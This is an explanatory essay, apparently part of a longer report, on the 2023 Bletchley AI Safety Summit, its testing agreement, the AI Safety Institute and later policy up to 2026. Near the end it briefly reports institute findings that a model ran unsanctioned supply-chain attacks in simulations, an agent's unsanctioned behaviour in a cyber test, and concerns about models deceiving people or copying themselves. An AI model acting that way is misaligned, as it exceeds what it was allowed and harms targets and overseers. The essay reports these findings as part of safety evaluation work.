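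Donelan's roundtable was the most practical. Participants wanted countries to nominate experts to the panel advising on the State of the Science Report, and to build on existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. They also discussed how frontier AI made disinformation easier to produce, in greater volume and with more realism, and some ministers feared for the many elections due the following year. They thought governments and industry would have to respond quickly and together. The official description of this session lists deepfakes and elections among its topics, so by Thursday the organisers had made some room for the wider agenda Harris wanted.

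Donelan chaired the remaining session with James Cleverly, the foreign secretary. Its summary lists good uses for AI, including catching fraud, translating languages, diagnosing cancer and making food supply chains more efficient, but it mentions no dangers from AI.

### The terms of the Lancaster House event

That evening Sunak returned to London to interview Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion. Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point where no*, reported that the interview lasted 50 minutes and that more than 300 business leaders attended. LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023), a news agency report, also says it lasted 50 minutes. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, reprinted from the Financial Times, says 40. The Guardian's *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm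 setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* (2023) says Downing Street had decided to give Musk a 40-minute slot. The interview may have run 10 minutes over, or the longer figure may include more of the audience's questions.

Nobody outside the room could watch the Musk conversation live. LBC reported that X, Musk's social network, streamed it afterwards. Journalists could attend but not ask questions, while guests from the technology industry could. According to the BBC's *'There will come a point when no job is needed'*, the organisers kept television cameras out and Downing Street released its own footage. A New Statesman writer who sat with the press said X had exclusive broadcast rights, but other channels could reuse its footage. These accounts are consistent if the government filmed the conversation and X showed it first. The government's copyright notice on a published transcript supports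 this explanation.

That transcript, published by the magazine Skeptic in June 2024, is the fullest text of the conversation, but it is incomplete. The editors describe their changes as minor, but they cut several long passages and altered some wording. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, quotes Musk as having been "somewhat of a Cassandra for quite a while", where Skeptic prints "somewhat concerned". A short Dailymotion clip, with a machine transcript, includes two of the missing exchanges.

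### What Sunak and Musk said

Sunak began by citing Bill Gates, who had said that nobody of their time had done more than Musk to push the bounds of science and innovation. He asked why someone with that record had spent a decade urging caution about AI. Musk said he had watched each GPT model improve on the last and could see where the trend was heading. He expected AI to do good on balance but compared it to a magic genie, saying that stories about unlimited wishes usually end badly.

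Sunak then told Musk that companies and leaders had agreed that day that governments should "ideally" test models before release, and asked what else governments should do. Musk answered that most software endangers nobody but a digital superintelligence might, so government had a role. He said Silicon Valley would find regulation annoying, but "having a referee is a good thing". He claimed to disagree with less than 1% of the regulations he dealt with. The New Statesman contrasted this with a post Musk had written less than a month earlier, which said civilisation was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time".

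Musk and Sunak discussed whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk thought AI's capabilities were growing at least fivefold a year, a speed that governments were not used to. He said it would be powerful for officials just to understand the models and warn the public, even without firm rules or enforcement. Sunak replied that he hoped to "do better than that".

Musk gave Sunak the support he wanted for inviting China, calling the invitation "essential". He said the objection to AI regulation he heard most often was that China would ignore any limits and take the lead. He had raised AI safety with Chinese leaders that year and found that they took it seriously. Sunak said China had engaged in the discussions "yesterday", which fits its absence from his sessions on Thursday.

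Musk had "a slight bias" towards open-source models because people can at least inspect them, but he added that a model is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers" and that nobody can predict what it will do by reading it. He put open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, a large gap at the rate of improvement he had described. His estimate has held up reasonably well. In late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest public closed ones, though the leading American companies also have better models they have not released. Sunak took Musk's point about unpredictability as a reason for governments to examine models during training as well as before release.

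On jobs, Sunak said that AI was already creating work and that most people would use it as a "co-pilot". Musk disagreed, saying, "There will come a point where no job is needed." He said people could still work for satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything and everyone would have a "universal high income". Sunak replied that he believed work gave people meaning, and asked where they would find drive and purpose without it. His reply is in the Dailymotion clip, but Skeptic leaves it out.

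The present labour market is nowhere near the point Musk described, though this doesn't prove him wrong, because he named no date. In *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), HRD America put American unemployment at 4.0%. There are signs of pressure on young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

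Sunak was most enthusiastic about a personal tutor for every child, which he thought was already within reach. He also described a plan to add AI to gov.uk, the government's website, so that someone who lost a passport hours before a flight could say so and get help. Musk agreed about tutors and named companionship as another use. He said an AI that remembered every conversation would know its user better than anyone else, and that such a friend would be great for one of his sons, who had trouble making friends. Sunak called this "a surprising answer", and Skeptic's text ends there.

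Reporters quoted much that is not in it. Musk worried about humanoid robots, which, unlike a car, can follow a person anywhere, and about a software update that might make them unfriendly. His remedy, according to Euronews (2023), was a "hardwired local cut-off" in each robot that nobody can change over the internet. The two men also talked about X. Musk defended its reliance on notes written by users instead of professional moderators, arguing that whoever appoints the censors controls information. Guests then asked about business and regulation, according to Gray's *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*. Musk thought Britain needed a "mindset change" in favour of new companies. Sunak agreed, and wondered how to import a culture in which people give up a regular pay cheque to start something and are "comfortable with failure".

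### Flattery or useful access?

Critics objected before Sunak and Musk had sat down. To advertise the event, Sunak posted a video in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte of We and AI, a non-profit that promotes understanding of AI, said in PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that this handed "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, suspected that the government cared more about being seen to take part than about asking the questions that mattered to people.

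Musk also had money at stake, since xAI competed with other companies at the summit. Hours before the interview, he posted a cartoon in which Britain, the United States, Europe and China voiced fears about AI while privately wanting to build it first. Sunak does not ask him about xAI or the cartoon in either published transcript, which is better evidence of soft questioning than the compliments are.

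The New Statesman called the conversation "a fawning, softball interview". Ed Vaizey, a former Conservative culture minister, told Sky News that inviting Musk was a "pathetic gimmick", and Labour's Jonathan Ashworth criticised the remark about pay cheques as out of touch during a cost-of-living crisis. Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential" and complained that Sunak had not challenged Musk's claims about optional work and AI friendship. Sunak did let the claim about friendship pass, but he objected to the one about work.

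Sunak defended holding the event on the grounds that Musk had both built AI and warned about it for over a decade, and that governments would have to work with the people developing the technology. A Conservative backbencher told PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that nobody could ignore a man with so much influence, but thought a question-and-answer session to promote X and Sunak's next career was "sycophantic and desperate". Gray found the evening too banal to love or hate. Sunak did benefit, because one of the best-known people in technology publicly supported a role for government and the invitation to China. The Independent's *Sunak defends Elon Musk interview* reported that he stood by the interview later that month when the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner told him in Parliament that the world had "cringed".

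Many people at a fringe event on the Wednesday already suspected that Sunak was auditioning for a job in technology. The New Statesman's writer thought it more likely that he wanted Musk's help in reaching voters. Sunak lost the 2024 election and later became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, both of which had been at Bletchley. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him telling chief executives that his work with "the two technology companies" had left him more convinced of how quickly AI would change things. Neither company belongs to Musk, and jobs that Sunak took about two years later are weak evidence of what he wanted from the conversation with Musk.

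## What do the chair's statements say, and what did they commit anyone to?

On 2 November the British government, as host, published three texts on the summit's results: the Chair's Summary, a statement on safety testing and a statement on the State of the Science Report. They are unsigned, are not treaties, and set no penalty for failing to do what they describe.

The Chair's Summary is the broadest of the three. The UK government wrote that the summary "seeks to reflect the discussions held", and it attributes most views to "participants" or "several attendees" without naming them. It also includes points that were "a priority for the UK itself" without marking them, so readers can't always tell the delegates' views from the UK's priorities. The only funding mentioned in any of the three texts is £80 million for AI projects across Africa, from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates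 Foundation and others.

### The agreement on testing

The testing statement came out of Sunak's Thursday session with the companies, which China did not attend. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists these participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

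They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the models. They "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing", to share results where they safely can, and to work towards common methods and standards.

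No company promises in the statement to hand over a model. The closest thing to a deadline is Britain's own goal of having its tests ready for the models due in 2024. Each government's role also covers models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so most of the work would fall to the US government. Britain's clearest claim was on London-based Google DeepMind, and Britain's access to the other companies' models would depend largely on their goodwill.

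The British government's other descriptions of the deal were stronger. Sunak called it "a landmark agreement" in his closing speech and said governments and companies would test new models together before release. The government called it "a historic agreement" in its press release. The Chair's Summary says countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing", a phrase that does not appear in the testing statement. It also says that the companies agreed to "support" independent evaluation of their next models, and that Britain welcomed their commitments to allow testing before release.

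The only record of the companies' firmest promises is therefore their host's account. The UK government's press release quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praising the new AI Safety Institute, but neither offers it access to a model. The companies most likely gave assurances at the summit or beforehand, on terms that nobody published.

Some reports from the time leave out xAI. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* names the other nine companies as parties to the arrangements. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) lists the same nine but calls them "eight companies", which is correct if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. It connects the list to a separate announcement in Sunak's speech that companies would deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had to their models. xAI was only months old and may not have given Britain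 any access to deepen. But Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, also posted that day that the testing agreement was with "eight major AI companies", so officials may have added xAI late. The statement includes xAI in both its web and PDF versions, and *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reports that the company took part in Thursday's sessions.

At the closing press conference, a journalist asked whether a non-binding agreement was enough. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) quotes Sunak's answer that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary". He argued that legislating then would take too long and that legislation should rest on evidence from the new institute's tests. UKTN (2023) reported that the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised the same day to make companies submit new models for independent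 tests before release. Labour won power in July 2024. More than a year later, Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025) reported that still no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation.

### The institute that would do the testing

The AI Safety Institute was the most concrete British contribution to the agreement. It was a permanent version of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. From the start, the institute could only warn people about a dangerous model, even if it had full access to it. In a passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, the government said the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for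 any release decisions".

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a significant change of approach. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, whereas the Chair's Summary had promised work on risks ranging from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. But Meyer's headline goes too far, because UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, still describes the institute as dedicated to safety and security research. By then the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

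The institute's recent work includes the national security testing that Sunak wanted. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. That range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

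The institute also studies how models behave when nobody has asked them to attack anything. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. The institute has also published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests.

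### Who let the testers in before release

By February 2024, some companies were taking part in voluntary tests. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The testing statement had not covered either point.

That spring, reports suggested that companies had not provided most of the promised access. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful language model publicly available at the time.

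Anthropic and OpenAI did later cooperate. Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before release.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, gave the institute no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model in March 2025, as TIME confirmed that August in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The 60 parliamentarians, from several parties, had signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". They accused Google of breaking pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which were more specific than the Bletchley statement. The Bletchley statement itself contained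 little that anyone could have enforced against Google.

Access varied by company and model, and the company with the best record in early 2024 had the most prominent lapse a year later. By December 2025 the government said the institute was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used, but it did not say that all of them took part.

Governments kept more of their promises under the plan, but they had promised less and had left themselves room to choose how to do it. At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU acknowledged the testing statement and commended one another's work on public bodies for AI safety, according to a text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024).

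### The State of the Science Report

More countries backed the scientific report than the testing plan, and China was among them. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) lists 29 countries and the EU as agreeing to support it. These were the EU and the 28 countries that had agreed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, plus Mexico.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, and promised to provide its staff. Under the chair's statement, his team would summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and identify what scientists most needed to study next. It would produce no new research and make no policy recommendations. A panel of experts from the participating countries would advise the team, which would publish its findings before the next summit.

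Sunak modelled the project on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. However, the UK government (2025) says no government or company influenced the content of Bengio's report. This gives his team more freedom, but also means no government has formally endorsed the findings.

This is the summit's most clearly kept promise. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025. Lewis Silkin's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts 100 expert authors, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. A second full edition appeared in February 2026.

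It is harder to show that governments have used the report. The team presented the first edition at the Paris summit in February 2025, where 58 countries signed a statement on AI. Knott objected in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement had nothing concrete on safety and did not mention the report.

Bengio's team now issues shorter updates between editions, and one bears directly on the voluntary approach favoured at Bletchley. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from November 2025, says the number of companies with frameworks for managing AI risk had more than doubled that year. It remained uncertain whether the frameworks worked in practice.

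### What the summit left for later

The Chair's Summary also lists eight "more ambitious policies" for future meetings to take up:

1. a legal or regulatory footing for voluntary commitments "in due course", with common international safety standards that scientists can measure;
2. in some circumstances, a presumption that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe, which would create "gates" before release;
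3. government testing early in a model's training, and tools to forecast its abilities before training starts;
4. limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users;
5. safety testing of models in use, with an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure;
6. open-source models, which might add to the risks but also help innovation and transparency;
7. action against the use of AI to interfere in elections;
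8. equity, so that the widest range of people share the benefits and are protected from harm.

The first five are policies, at least in outline, while the rest are closer to subjects for discussion. Support for them also varied. "Multiple participants" suggested the legal footing, and there was "agreement" on the need for common standards. Proof of safety is introduced only with "it was suggested", without saying by whom. It would have changed the industry more than anything else here, because developers could no longer have released a model just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

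The list omits the pause in frontier development that Josephine Teo's group had raised on Wednesday. It covers discussions "across the Summit", so the day the idea came up does not alone explain the omission. The Chair's Summary gives no reason. Officials may have judged that too few people supported a pause, or Sunak's government may not have wanted one on the agenda for Seoul and Paris.

The dispute over open models has since become more pressing, because a shorter lag behind the leading models gives governments less time to prepare. In the institute's internal evaluations in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind, and UK AISI later found a narrower gap in cyber capabilities. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps.

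### The same promise in 2026

The wording on outside testing had hardened little by the time of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. In the text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence then adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". According to the Chair's Summary, the companies had agreed in 2023 to "support" evaluation that was "appropriate". The Paris text uses the same verb with more qualifications, but this time companies put their names to the text containing the promise.

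Other parts of the Paris Call go further than anything agreed at Bletchley. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and governments agree to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The Call also includes a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this requires little where there are none.

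Fewer of the important players signed. The Dutch list has nine governments, including Britain, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list seems more reliable on the governments, since the Netherlands signed the text. On both lists, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are the only signatories from the ten companies at Bletchley. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the text lacked teeth.

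### Success or empty promises?

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gave one of the more favourable verdicts at the time. He thought the summit's announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. Sunak had arranged the event quickly and could not count on securing any of these announcements. But Gill included among the results an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing", which the testing statement does not contain. He also doubted that British influence would last. He thought the voluntary arrangements might soon become legal requirements in the United States and Europe, and that governments were "still playing catch-up" with a commercially driven technology.

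Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, made one of the sharpest criticisms in the British government's own press release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The history of access to models supports him, because Anthropic and OpenAI could take part late, and Google DeepMind could skip a model, without breaking any rule. Gill's praise is fair for a summit organised in five months, and the report and the institute have both lasted. But Marles made the stronger argument about testing, which Sunak presented as the landmark.

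PauseAI welcomed the testing agreement as "a step in the right direction" but thought it dangerous to rely on. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it objected that models can leak, as Meta's LLaMA had, and that users can add or discover abilities after release. It also said that nobody knew how to test safely whether a model could copy itself, or how to tell whether it deceived people, and that some models could be dangerous while still inside the laboratory. That last concern looks stronger now, because the research model behind OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was unreleased. A test just before release would have come too late. Government testing during training, which the Chair's Summary left for later meetings, would have had a better chance of catching the problem.
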